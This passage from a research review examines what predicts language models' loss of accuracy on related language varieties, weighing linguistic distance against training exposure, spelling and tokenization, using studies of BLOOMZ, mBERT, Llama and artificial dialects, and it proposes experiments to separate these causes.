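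Similarity in the customs of scientific writing predicted transfer better than linguistic similarity did. Chinese and Russian are unrelated, but abstracts in both usually skip the background and begin with the objective. Only four of 24,649 Chinese sentences were labeled "background", and no Russian ones were. Similarity in such patterns correlated with transfer at 0.31 to 0.37, partly because models that did well in their own training language also did well in others. After the researchers allowed for that, similarity in how often each label occurs was still significant in three of the four models, while linguistic similarity was significant in none. The significance tests are somewhat lenient because they treat pairs that share a language as independent.

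The study also found an asymmetry that no ordinary distance can explain, since the distance between two languages is the same in both directions. Qwen scored 0.642 out of 1 when it learned from Japanese and was tested on Chinese, but 0.451 when it learned from Chinese and was tested on Japanese.

In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) prompted six small language models with four worked examples in one language, followed by a question in another, on seven tasks. Syntactic, genealogical and phonological similarity between the languages mostly did not correlate with the models' scores. The similarity of the model's internal representations of the two languages was a better predictor.

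One of the study's figures suggests why. Languages with higher test scores seemed to be worse sources of examples, with a correlation of −0.93, but this would happen even if the language of the examples made no difference. The average for English as a source leaves out the tests in English, which have the highest scores, so it would be the lowest. The strong correlation is therefore a sign that the examples' language had little effect, which would leave little for linguistic similarity to predict. The models had also learned the test languages in training, so the study is a poor guide to what happens with a variety they have hardly seen.

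The mechanisms language models use for grammar show the clearest link with syntactic distance, but the link depends on how it is measured. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that these mechanisms carry over better between syntactically similar languages. For agreement in number and gender, the effect of distance was stronger in larger models.

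*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) examined 17 languages. Simple classifiers that read grammatical information from a model's internal state transferred less well between languages as syntactic distance grew, with a correlation of −0.66. The researchers then altered the internal state directly to push the model towards grammatical sentences. This also worked across languages, but its effect was not proportional to distance. The correlation needs some caution because the classifiers did no better than chance in four of the languages even without any transfer, and they were generally worse in languages that differed more from the rest.

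### The same rate of loss in every task

Bafna and colleagues' results with artificial languages are evidence against the best predictor depending on the task. The mean loss for each type of change rose at about the same rate in translation, XNLI and XStoryCloze, and they concluded that a model's result on one task can help estimate its result on another.

That applies only to averages, because losses on individual artificial languages varied far more in the two classification tasks than in translation. The table gives the standard deviation of these losses for Hindi, in percentage points, for each type of change.

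| Change (noise rate) | Translation | XNLI | XStoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words (0.5 function, 0.3 content) | 4.4 | 18.1 | 16.5 |
| Suffixes (0.5) | 2.6 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| Sounds (0.1) | 4.6 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Average | 3.9 | 14.9 | 12.8 |

Bafna and colleagues explain the difference by what each task requires. A translation score adds up small successes and failures over every word, so it matters little which words the program altered. A classification may depend on one or two words. For example, an invented XNLI item might pair "All the shops were closed" with "She bought bread at a shop". A model needs to recognise *closed* to detect the contradiction, but it could miss *bread* and still answer correctly.

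XNLI has an extra weak point in its label words. The test program compares the probabilities the model assigns to three words in the test language, such as those for "yes", "no" and "maybe". If the noise process alters one of these words, the change can affect the answers to all 300 questions. Bafna and colleagues found XNLI highly sensitive to such changes.

The choice of label words can lower accuracy even on unaltered text. When the team used *No* as the Spanish label for a contradiction, BLOOMZ predicted it every time and scored about 33%, the same as guessing. They suspected that this was because English has the same word. A poor XNLI score in a related variety may therefore reflect the test builder's choice of three label words.

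Another, simpler reason for the wide spread is that BLOOMZ scored so little above chance on the classification tasks that a few changed answers move the loss a lot. In raw scores, the average spreads for Hindi are about 2.2 BLEU, 2.6 points on XNLI (about eight of 300 questions) and 1.7 points on XStoryCloze (about five of 300). If the model were guessing at random on a third of the stories, its score would vary by about five questions by chance. So the reliance on particular words is plausible, and the label words are a documented problem, but the table alone does not prove either. In Arabic the order of the two classification tasks was reversed, with spreads of 8.9 for XNLI and 16.4 for XStoryCloze.

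The same variation limits the main claim. With spreads like those for Hindi and only five or six languages in each average, the mean losses in the classification tasks are uncertain by about 6 percentage points. Using several noise rates makes the slopes more certain than any single point, but moderate differences between tasks could still have gone unnoticed. "About the same rate" is therefore a fair description of the results, though they do not show that the rates are equal.

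### Whether the two findings conflict

They would conflict if they applied to the same languages and models. Suppose that loss is roughly a sum of separate effects:

loss = (slope for sounds × sound distance) + (slope for suffixes × suffix distance) + …

Blaschke and colleagues found that the best predictor varies by task, so the slopes must differ between tasks. If the slopes were the same, every task would rank the related varieties in the same order and have the same best predictor.

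But a correlation depends on more than the slope. If the distances are independent of each other, then:

correlation = slope × spread of the distance / spread of the loss

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a complete change of syntax lowered a model's score by 100 points. In a worldwide sample, syntactic distance might have a standard deviation of 0.15, which would produce 15 points of variation. If total losses had a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation between syntactic distance and loss would be 0.6. Among close relatives of Hindi, syntactic distance might have a standard deviation of 0.01, which would produce one point of variation. BLOOMZ's measured translation losses on five relatives of Hindi have a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the correlation would be only about 0.1, even though a given syntactic difference does the same harm in both samples.

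The two lines of research probably find different predictors mainly because they compare different languages. Syntax varies greatly between Hindi, Japanese and Arabic but very little between Hindi and Awadhi. Regular sound change is a relation between cognates, so it can't be measured between unrelated languages, which have none. The 0.57 for parsing is therefore not evidence that syntax causes much of the loss in Bhojpuri.

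Another difference is that Bafna and colleagues measured the loss of one finished model, while Blaschke and colleagues compared models trained on different languages. This seems to matter less. Liu and colleagues and Qian and Scherrer also tested finished models, but on languages from many families, and their results look more like those of Blaschke and colleagues, in that syntax often predicts the scores and sound systems do not.

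The model's input explains some of the remaining difference between the BLOOMZ results and the topic experiments. BLOOMZ received the same kind of tokens in all three tasks, so its results could not vary with the type of input, which caused the most variation in the topic experiments. The tasks were also similar, since translation, inference and story completion all require the model to understand what the words mean.

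The two views disagree about grammatical tasks, which may well behave differently. The ending of the invented word *tolvishing* suggests a verb form even though nobody can translate the stem, while *feedenk* has a readable stem but a damaged grammatical ending. A tagger should therefore probably lose more accuracy from changed suffixes, and less from replaced content words, than a translation model does. If so, the slopes depend on the task even among closely related languages. Bafna and colleagues warned that their conclusions might change for other kinds of task.

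### An experiment that would decide between them

This is fairly easy to test with the noise processes, because they alter words one at a time and keep the order, so each word's part of speech and grammatical links stay valid. Researchers could alter the Hindi texts in Universal Dependencies in the same way as the texts in the translation and topic tests, then give all of these texts to one model trained on each task in Hindi.

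Comparing the ratio between slopes across tasks would test this view. If distance alone determines the loss, and replacing content words lowers translation accuracy, say, twice as much as changing suffixes does, it should also lower accuracy about twice as much in tagging, parsing and topic classification. If the task matters, the ratio should be lower in tagging, where changing suffixes might even cause the larger loss. Repeating the test with a classifier that uses letter sequences would show how much of any difference comes from the input.

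Two additions would connect this to the worldwide studies. One is to change word order by a controlled amount, which the grammatical links in the texts make possible. The other is to train a new tagger on each artificial language and test it on ordinary Hindi. The same languages would then provide both slopes for a finished model and correlations for choosing a training language.

The label words should stay unaltered. Classification needs many more artificial languages than translation. With the spreads found for Hindi, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two mean losses would take about five languages per setting in translation but about 70 in XNLI. Bafna and colleagues needed roughly 15 minutes for each evaluation, so 70 languages would take less than a day on one graphics processor. Bhojpuri could be used to check the artificial results, since it already has test sets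 for tagging, parsing, topic classification and translation.

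## The view that exposure in training explains much of the loss

Most languages that differ greatly from English also have far less text on the web, and so in training data. When a model does badly in Yoruba, the cause may be that Yoruba is unlike the languages the model performs well in, that the model was trained on little Yoruba text, or both. The view described in this section is that exposure in training explains much of the loss.

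Few researchers would dispute that a model trained on as much Bhojpuri as Hindi would do about equally well in both. Researchers disagree about why losses differ among varieties with little text. If a model loses 10% of its score in one variety and 50% in another, the second may be more distant from the reference language or just rarer in the training data.

### How distance can stand in for exposure

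*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compared activity inside language models with activity in human brains. In models trained mainly on English, the correlation between a language's share of the training text and its typological distance had a strength of 0.89. A correlation that strong can make distance look important when it has no effect. If exposure alone determined a model's scores and correlated with them at 0.8, distance would still correlate with the scores at about −0.71 (0.89 × 0.8, with the sign reversed). That is as strong as some of the correlations Liu and colleagues found between syntactic distance from English and accuracy in maths.

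In the brain study, training share correlated with the match between models and brains at a strength of 0.47 when distance was held constant, and distance correlated with it at 0.34 when training share was held constant. This favours exposure slightly, but the study covered few languages, and the researchers want the effect of distance confirmed in at least ten.

Other evidence for similarity has the same weakness. *Similarity All The Way Up* (Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin, 2026) examined how models represent 38 Indo-European languages. Across eight models, those that grouped the languages more like their family tree tended to score higher on XNLI, with a correlation of 0.81. But models trained on many languages matched the tree better than English versions of the same design, so exposure may explain both the closer match and the higher scores.

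Among close relatives, a variety assumed to be unseen may have been in the training data. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) lists the mix of 420 languages used to train its multilingual models, each on a trillion tokens. Hindi made up 1.42% of the mix, or about 14 billion tokens. Bhojpuri made up 0.0034%, Maithili 0.0017% and Magahi 0.0007%. Even so, Bhojpuri's share comes to 34 million tokens, enough to fill more than a hundred books.

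*Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) trained small models on 100 million words, divided in varying proportions between English and either Spanish or Chinese. The models scored relatively well in the second language even when it made up only a small share of the words. If the same is true of Bhojpuri, a researcher who assumes that a model's training data contained none of it could mistake the benefit of those 34 million tokens for an effect of the language's closeness to Hindi.

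### Evidence for exposure

The clearest example is the topic classifiers that used mBERT's representations, whose accuracy was hard to predict from similarity. Blaschke and colleagues report these average accuracies for a classifier that learned the task in one language and was tested in another:

| | mBERT saw the test language | mBERT did not |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT saw the classifier's training language | 68.3% | 36.1% |
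| mBERT did not | 46.5% | 33.2% |

Whether mBERT had seen the test language in pretraining mattered more than whether it had seen the classifier's training language. If it had seen the training language, also having seen the test language added 32 points. Having seen the training language added 22 points when mBERT had also seen the test language, but only 3 when it had not. A developer therefore gains little by training a classifier in a well-covered language if the underlying model hasn't seen the test language.

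Exposure may not explain the whole difference, because the groups contain different languages. Many of mBERT's 104 languages are related European languages, so pairs in the first cell are probably closer on average. Blaschke and colleagues note that transfer also worked well for languages closely related to one that mBERT had seen.

Part of the penalty may also come from the tokenizer. When mBERT's tokenizer can't build a word from its vocabulary, it replaces the whole word with an "unknown" token. Blaschke and colleagues suspect that this is why classifiers trained and tested in the same language did worse with mBERT (58.2%) than with counts of letter sequences (66.7%). This is an effect of exposure, since the vocabulary comes from the training text. But further training on the missing languages would not remove it unless the vocabulary changed too.

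Exposure to the reference language also seems to matter. Bafna and colleagues found that BLOOMZ's mean loss in translation was higher on artificial relatives of German, Arabic, Indonesian and Hindi than on those of French and Spanish, which made up more of its training data. They altered all six languages at the same noise rates, so a difference in distance probably does not explain the gap. They concluded that more exposure to a language improves a model's performance on that language's unseen relatives. But with only six languages, the gap could have other causes, such as the rich word structure of Arabic and Indonesian.

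Experiments that deliberately vary the training text are more conclusive. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) trained small models on different mixtures of English, Dutch and Chinese. A language's share of the text explained 50–52% of the variation in zero-shot scores in that language, so exposure clearly affected the scores, but about half of the variation remained unexplained even in this controlled setting. After further training on the tasks, a language's share of the text explained 37% of the variation in English and Dutch but only 14% in Chinese.

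### Dialects with almost no training text

If exposure explained all of the loss, models should lose similar amounts of accuracy on varieties with equally little training text. In *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023) compared translation systems on 30 dialects of seven languages. They expressed each dialect's BLEU score as a percentage of the score of that language's best-performing dialect, then looked for factors that correlated with this percentage.

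| | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Income per person | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Number of speakers | −0.13 | 0.04 |

Kantharuban and colleagues had expected larger and richer communities to get better translations. They suggested that the systems had hardly any training text even in widely spoken dialects, so a dialect's score depended on how closely it resembled the standard variety. On this account, the lack of text causes the gap, and distance determines its size. However, the study did not measure how much dialect text the systems were trained on, and 16 of the 30 dialects were Arabic.

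They also trained two of the systems further on increasing amounts of dialect text. In some cases a small amount closed the gap, and in others it hardly helped. Translation of vernacular Malay improved quickly in OpusMT, a system from the University of Helsinki, but only a little in Meta's NLLB. With the same Low German data, OpusMT got better at translating from Low German into English but stayed poor in the other direction. The benefit of more exposure therefore depends on the model and the task, as well as the amount of text.

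More training in general did not close the gap. Mandarin dialects scored about the same in NLLB and OpusMT, but differed significantly in Google's system, which translated Mandarin better overall. Kantharuban and colleagues concluded that more training data makes the dialect gap worse. This seems to conflict with BLOOMZ's lower losses on languages close to French and Spanish. But the three translation systems also differ in size and design, whereas Bafna and colleagues compared languages within one model. If nearly all the extra text is in the standard variety, it may also help that variety more than its dialects.

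### Twelve languages and three large models

In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 short comprehension questions in 12 languages. One question was whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary. The table gives the accuracy for six of the 12 languages.

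| | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

None of the models did best in English, which ranked only eighth for DeepSeek-V3. English almost certainly has more training text than Spanish or Italian, so exposure alone can't explain the ranking. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that tokenizers may suit some languages better than others.

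Lexical distance from Spanish predicted lower accuracy in all three models. The odds of a correct answer fell by 45% in GPT-4o, 33% in Grok-3 and 32% in DeepSeek-V3 for each standard deviation of extra distance. A 45% fall in the odds would take a model from 90% accuracy to about 83%. Distance from English had much weaker effects, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly as that distance increased.

These results are weaker evidence for distance than they appear. Moskvina and colleagues measured distance from Spanish because the models did best in Spanish, and part of the correlation comes from that choice. The very high statistical significance is also misleading, because the roughly 60,000 answers per model come from only 12 languages.

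Moskvina and colleagues also controlled poorly for exposure. They used the number of speakers, a weak indicator of how much text people publish online or how much of it developers collect. Catalan has the fewest speakers of the 12 languages, yet GPT-4o did better in it than in English. Among languages in the Latin alphabet, DeepSeek-V3 was less accurate in those with more speakers. But in other scripts, all three models were more accurate in languages with more speakers.

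Languages close to Spanish also benefit from a large supply of text in related languages. A model trained on little Catalan has still been trained on a great deal of Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. If text in close relatives counts as exposure, distance from Spanish partly measures exposure.

### Training on equal amounts of text

Longpre and colleagues reduced this problem by fixing the amount of text. They trained one model on a single language and another on equal amounts of that language and a second one. They then checked how many tokens the bilingual model needed to predict text in the first language as well as the single-language model did after 42 billion tokens:

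transfer score = (84 billion − tokens the bilingual model needed) / 42 billion

If the second language made no difference, the bilingual model would need 84 billion tokens, half of them in the first language, and the score would be 0. A positive score means the second language helped. The average score was −0.23 (about 94 billion tokens) for pairs that share a script and −0.39 (about 100 billion) for pairs that don't. Scores were also higher for pairs in the same family, and some close relatives, such as Indonesian and Malay, clearly helped each other.

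Similarity did not fully explain which partner languages helped most. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, more than any other language. Hebrew was among the top five for 11, although it is unrelated to most languages in the study. The quality of the available text may partly explain this.

The full table of scores covers 38 languages, but Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than 100 pairs directly. They estimated the rest by training a multilingual model further on one language at a time and observing how its predictions in the others changed. The estimates agreed well with the measured scores (R² = 0.85), but the multilingual model had already seen the languages in very unequal amounts, so exposure was not equal for most pairs.

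Longpre and colleagues also combined exposure and transfer in a single formula. Leaving out a correction for repeated text, it is:

effective text = text in the language + (weight × text in each of three other languages) + (weight × all remaining text)

Each of the three languages has its own weight, which reflects how much its text helps. For new mixtures of languages, the formula explained 64% of the variation in prediction error when it counted only text in the language itself, and 66% when it also counted all other text with a single weight. With separate weights for the three other languages, it explained 82%. So it matters which languages the other text is in, which fits the distance view. On that view, the distance between Hindi and Bhojpuri would determine how much each token of Hindi helps a model predict Bhojpuri.

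### Predicting transfer from typology

In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen and colleagues trained and tested their typological model on the ATLAS scores, using 387 features of 24 languages. They left out one language at a time and predicted the scores of every pair that included it. The predictions correlated with the ATLAS scores at 0.705, compared with 0.62 for a control model that used script, family, branch, region and number of Wikipedia articles.

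We can't confirm from the data that this gap is real. Harmsen and colleagues had also chosen the model's settings using the languages they tested it on. When they chose the settings without the test language, the correlation was 0.58. When they gave the typological model only five features, the same number as the control, its advantage disappeared.

Even a clear advantage would not show that distance matters more than exposure, because only one of the control's five descriptors, the Wikipedia count, is a proxy for the amount of text. The other four are closely related to linguistic distance.

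The typological model can also predict well without using similarity. If Swahili is left out, the training data still pairs English with 22 other languages, so the model can learn to recognise English by its features and that English is usually a helpful partner. When both languages in a pair were new, which ruled this out, the correlation fell to about 0.41. That figure is the relevant one for languages outside the table, and it suggests that typology has some predictive value of its own, but much less than the headline result implies.

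Harmsen and colleagues then removed the part of each score that they could predict from Wikipedia size, script, family and geography. English had been the best partner on average, but after this adjustment Marathi and Filipino came first. The top languages varied when the team repeated the analysis, but English consistently fell. Much of the apparent value of English as a training language may therefore come from its abundant text.

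*ÜberWeb* (2026) provides more direct evidence that distance matters, because it changed only the English part of the training data. Better English text improved results in 12 of 13 other languages. The improvement was smaller for languages further from English, with correlations of −0.62 and −0.70 for two measures of distance. The second measure was how poorly a model trained only on English predicted text in the other language. It may partly reflect exposure, since English web pages often contain some Spanish or French.

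### What artificial languages hold constant

BLOOMZ could not have seen the artificial languages of Bafna and colleagues in training, and its exposure to Hindi was the same whether the noise rate was 0.1 or 0.5. The larger loss of accuracy at 0.5 must therefore come from the changes to the text. This is the best evidence that linguistic distance reduces accuracy independently of exposure.

The method does not remove the effect of exposure to the reference language. Dividing by the reference score corrects for BLOOMZ's weaker German, but not for how well the model handles unfamiliar forms of German words. A model trained on a lot of French has probably seen more misspellings and regional words, and it can better guess unfamiliar words from context. Each slope therefore depends on how much of the reference language the model saw in training.

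For individual words, the two explanations are hard to separate even in principle. Sicilian *libbiri* is difficult for a model because it differs from Italian *liberi*, but a model trained on enough examples of *libbiri* could interpret it without relying on the Italian word. Distance should therefore matter most where exposure is low. *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that distance harmed translations by GPT-4 and Llama 2 less in languages with more training text. As with the comprehension study, the analysis has far more sentences (about 122,000 results) than languages, so it probably overstates how certain this pattern is.

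### Data that would separate the two causes

Testing more languages would help, but inefficiently. If exposure and distance correlate at 0.89, a study needs about 1 / (1 − 0.89²), or 4.8, times as many languages to estimate either effect as precisely as it could if the two were uncorrelated. Looking for varieties in which the two diverge would be better, such as a close relative with almost no text and a more distant one with plenty.

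Testing this view requires knowing what a model was trained on, which developers often don't disclose. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual grammar test, found that the languages in training data were poorly reported. Scores for the Aya, Llama and Qwen models seemed to follow each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but Gemma's did not, so web shares are an unreliable substitute for actual shares of the training data. Where the training data is public, researchers can count the text in each language. However, language identification software can easily mistake Bhojpuri for Hindi, so someone who knows both would need to check a sample.

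Training new models would give a clearer answer. Researchers could create artificial relatives of Hindi at four noise rates and train separate models with none, 1 million, 10 million or 100 million words of each. All 16 models should train on the same amount of Hindi, with text in an unrelated language making up the rest. If exposure matters more than distance, the loss should fall steeply as the amount of text grows and differ little between noise rates once a model has trained on some of the variety. If distance matters more, the gaps between noise rates should persist. Repeating the experiment with less Hindi would measure the effect of exposure to the reference language.

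The bilingual models trained on 100 million words had only 124 million parameters, so such experiments need not require much compute. Researchers could run a similar test with real Bhojpuri by training two models on the same public data, removing the Bhojpuri text for one of them, and comparing their scores. Bhojpuri's distance from Hindi would be the same for both models, so the difference in scores would measure the effect of direct exposure.

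## How much damage changes in sound and spelling do

BLOOMZ's scores fell steeply when Bafna and colleagues altered the sounds of a reference language at low rates. Estimated sound distances between real related varieties and their reference languages range from 0.03 to 0.15, and even the distances for very close relatives corresponded to a significant loss.

Altering some words in a sentence can also make a model fail to translate unaltered words nearby. One German sentence, altered at a rate of 0.1, originally said that certain places offer special food, drink and entertainment to keep their guests happy. *Besonderes Angebot* ("special offer") became *bejondehes Ancebot*, which BLOOMZ translated as "a very nice apartment". BLOOMZ also left *Speisen* ("food") and *Unterhaltung* ("entertainment") in German, although the program had not changed either word and BLOOMZ had translated both correctly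 in the original sentence.

At half that rate, an Indonesian sentence about satellite phones had four misspelled words, including *tirpencil* for *terpencil* ("remote"), but BLOOMZ still got its meaning right.

### Why small rates matter

At a noise rate of 0.1, about 48% of seven-letter words stay intact (0.9⁷). At 0.05, a rate typical of languages related to Hindi, about 70% do (0.95⁷).

| Noise rate | Seven-letter words left intact | Real varieties with this estimated distance, and their translation loss |
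|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 81% | Moroccan Arabic, 9% |
| 0.05 | 70% | Magahi, 27%; Awadhi, 34%; Chhattisgarhi, 41% |
| 0.07 | 60% | Bhojpuri, 43% |
| 0.10 | 48% | Danish, 60%; Swedish, 60% |
| 0.15 | 32% | Icelandic, 90% |

The losses in the last column come from all the differences between the languages, not just those in sound. Icelandic, for example, also uses different words from German for most content words. Maithili, which is not in the table, has the lowest sound distance of the five relatives of Hindi (0.04) and the highest loss (50%).

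The calculation assumes that the sounds in a word change independently. This is true of the artificial languages, except when the same combination of a sound and its neighbours occurs twice in a word. Real sound changes are less independent, because a single rule, such as the one that gives Sicilian a final *u* where Italian has *o*, affects many combinations at once. If changes cluster in the same words, more words stay intact but the altered ones are harder to recognise.

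Every combination also counts equally toward the noise rate, however often it occurs, so a change in the German ending *-en* adds no more than a change in a rare consonant cluster, even though it alters far more text. This may be why sound noise had the most variable effect on translation, especially in Arabic, where the standard deviation of the loss was 6.9 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for suffixes and 2.8 for words.

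The estimates for real varieties probably understate how much the sounds have changed. Bafna and colleagues counted a changed letter only if the letters on both sides of it were the same in the two languages. They also left out pairs of words that differed too much overall, and could count these as replaced content words instead. The threshold they used for German would exclude Italian *albero* and Sicilian *àrvulu*, although the two words are cognates.

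Bafna and colleagues examined BLOOMZ's translations of 70 Awadhi sentences. They attributed only one of the 43 faulty translations to a sound change, and most of the others to suffixes and function words. This is weaker evidence against the steep curve than it first seems, because the labels partly describe where a change occurs. If a function word has a different vowel in Awadhi, the change probably counts under function words, even if a regular sound change caused it.

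### Misspelled text and newer models

Tests with typing errors give some indication of whether models newer than BLOOMZ read altered spelling better. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families in up to 12 languages. Their program imitates slips on each language's keyboard, such as hitting a neighbouring key.

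With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' average score on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, fell from just over 50 to about 45, while their XNLI scores hardly changed. Scores on school maths fell further, from about 40 to about 27, with seven typos for every ten words. Larger models were more robust, with the smallest Gemma model losing 9.9% of its score and the largest 3.7%. But *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) found that typos also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on MMLU.

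These results probably understate how much accuracy models lose on a related variety. One typo per ten words changes much less of the text than a sound noise rate of 0.05, which alters about three in ten longer words. Unlike a typo, a sound change also affects every occurrence of a word, so the familiar spelling appears nowhere in the text.

Exposure during training probably matters as well. Models handled realistic keyboard slips better than errors unrelated to the keyboard layout, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained similar slips. A model is much less likely to have seen the spellings of a language variety that people rarely write.

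### How altered spelling changes the tokens

Srivastava and Chiang measured how Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits the same sentences in a standard language and its dialects.

| | Tokens per word, standard | Tokens per word, dialects | Letters per token, standard | Letters per token, dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.78 | 1.88 | 3.29 | 2.82 |
| Italian | 1.82 | 2.14 | 3.12 | 2.58 |
| Arabic | 5.43 | 5.46 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

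German dialects need only 6% more tokens per word than standard German, but this understates the change because the dialect words are shorter and should need fewer tokens. Multiplying tokens per word by letters per token gives a rough word length of 5.9 letters in standard German and 5.3 in the dialects. Letters per token fell by 14% in German and 17% in Italian.

Counting tokens also misses cases where one token replaces another. Standard German *Regnet es heute* ("Is it raining today") has four tokens, *Reg*, *net*, *es* and *heute*. The South Tyrolean version, *Regnt s heinte*, has five, *Reg*, *nt*, *s*, *he* and *inte*. The count rises by one, but the two versions share only *Reg*.

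Arabic hardly changes because the tokenizer already splits standard Arabic into pieces little more than one letter long. Changing a letter therefore usually changes one token and leaves the rest of the word as it was. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found a similar pattern with typos. Tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tended to be more vulnerable to errors such as *doctro* for *doctor*, while tokenizers with smaller units split the misspelled word more consistently.

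Fragmentation is only part of the explanation. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that tokenizers handle Indian and Singaporean English more efficiently than standard American English, yet Pan and colleagues measured clear losses in Singaporean English. The effect of fragmentation also seems to depend on the task. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (2025) found that differences in token counts are more closely associated with results in tasks that involve grammar or marking parts of a text than in tasks that depend on meaning.

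### Pronunciation and spelling

In *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025) compared how well models handle a dialect in writing and in speech. They trained text and speech models on standard German to recognise what a user is asking a virtual assistant to do, in requests such as "Remind me to call Stephanie on Tuesday". They then tested the models on German and Bavarian versions of one set of requests. One native speaker of both recorded all the spoken versions.

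The text model XLM-R base and the speech model Whisper small make a good comparison because they are about the same size and scored similarly in standard German (78.6% and 80.3%). In Bavarian, XLM-R base scored 57.0%, a loss of about 22 points, while Whisper small scored 69.2%, a loss of 11, even though the recordings contained every difference in pronunciation. Much of the text model's loss must therefore come from receiving the dialect as letters and tokens rather than from how different the dialect sounds.

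The comparison isn't perfect, because the two models were trained on different data and the speech models' training data is not public. But that data probably included very little Bavarian, since even the best speech model got about two-thirds of the words wrong when transcribing it.

An experiment with Swiss German gives more direct evidence that spelling matters. Text models averaged 54.0% accuracy at identifying sentence topics in standard German and 43.7% in written Swiss German. When the models were given Whisper large-v3 transcripts of recordings of the Swiss sentences, the average rose to 52.7%, recovering nine of the ten lost points. Whisper tends to write dialect speech as if it were standard German. The models scored only 32% to 37% on text from other transcription systems, which work out letters from the sound alone. Whisper also replaces some dialect grammar with standard grammar,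 so the recovery isn't due to spelling alone.

Swiss German and Bavarian have no standard spelling, so two people who pronounce a word alike may spell it differently. Other spelling differences reflect pronunciation. For example, *heute* ("today") is *hüt* in a sentence from Bern and *höt* in one from Lucerne, and *Hilfe* ("help") is *Hiuf* and *Helf*. A model could learn a regular sound difference from a few examples and apply it to new words, but it can't predict a writer's choices. Sound noise is consistent throughout an artificial language, so it may understate the difficulty of reading a variety without a standard spelling.

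Spelling can also hide differences in pronunciation, which then cannot hurt a text model's accuracy. The Arabic word for "heart" is usually written the same way whether people say *qalb*, *galb* or *ʾalb*. Bafna and colleagues examined eight Arabic varieties, all with estimated sound distances between 0.03 and 0.05. BLOOMZ's losses on them range from 9% to 56%, which sound differences that appear in spelling can hardly explain.

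### Training a model on artificial dialects

If sound changes cause much of the loss, teaching a model to read them should improve its scores on real varieties. The results of *DialUp!* support this. Training M2M-100 on about 100,000 altered sentences per reference language added 4.1 BLEU on poorly translated varieties. That is a large gain from a starting average of 10.7, especially as the added training data contained no text in the real varieties. Training on sentences with random noise added only 0.4 BLEU. Training on the unaltered sentences also added only 0.4, so more practice translating the reference language can't explain the improvement.

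Individual translations show what the model learned. Before training, M2M-100 produced no translation for *açıqklama* in Crimean Tatar, a relative of Turkish. After training, it gave "announcement", the meaning of Turkish *açıklama*. It also initially copied the Ligurian phrase *da redue a mortalitæ do Ebola* (Italian *da ridurre la mortalità dell'Ebola*) unchanged, but after training translated it as "to reduce Ebola mortality".

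For relatives of Hindi, such training repaired about a quarter of the loss. M2M-100 scored 33.4 BLEU on Hindi and an average of 12.6 on four related varieties, and training on artificial dialects with all types of change added 5.4 points to that average. Most of the improvement probably comes from learning to undo sound changes, since training with sound noise alone did about as well. The full damage from sound changes is probably larger, because the training can't have repaired all of it. However, some of these changes occur in suffixes and function words, and swapping function words for their Hindi equivalents helped even more.

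The method seemed to work best on languages moderately distant from the reference language. Very close relatives have little to repair, and distant ones differ in many words that no sound change can connect. The pattern is tentative because similarity to the reference language did not correlate significantly with the gains and because the language families cover different ranges of distance.

### When random errors work better

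When Srivastava and Chiang continued training Llama-2-7B on altered web text, random letter errors usually helped more than sound changes. They left half of the documents unaltered and changed the rest to varying degrees. They then kept the model fixed while they trained classifiers on the standard language.

The table gives average scores on dialects. The scores are accuracy for intent (what a user wants), topic and sentiment, and F1 for slots (details such as times) and names. F1 combines the share of items the classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right.

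| | Original model | Trained on unaltered text | Random letter errors | Sound changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, intent | 61.1 | 65.4 | 71.2 | 67.4 |
| German, slots | 14.7 | 16.1 | 18.7 | 16.9 |
| German, names | 42.7 | 42.7 | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| Italian, intent | 70.4 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| Italian, slots | 18.1 | 20.2 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Italian, names | 51.6 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 51.6 |
| Arabic, topic | 73.9 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
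| Arabic, sentiment | 54.5 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Arabic, names | 50.3 | 54.0 | 52.7 | 50.1 |

Random errors gave the best result in six of the nine rows, even counting two other methods, splitting words at random points and swapping tokens. Unaltered text is the fairest baseline, because more training in the standard language already helped. Random errors did better than this baseline in seven rows, while sound changes did so in only four, three of them German. In Arabic, sound changes never did better than unaltered text. This is plausible because Arabic spelling leaves out many sound differences and the tokenizer already splits Arabic words almost into letters.

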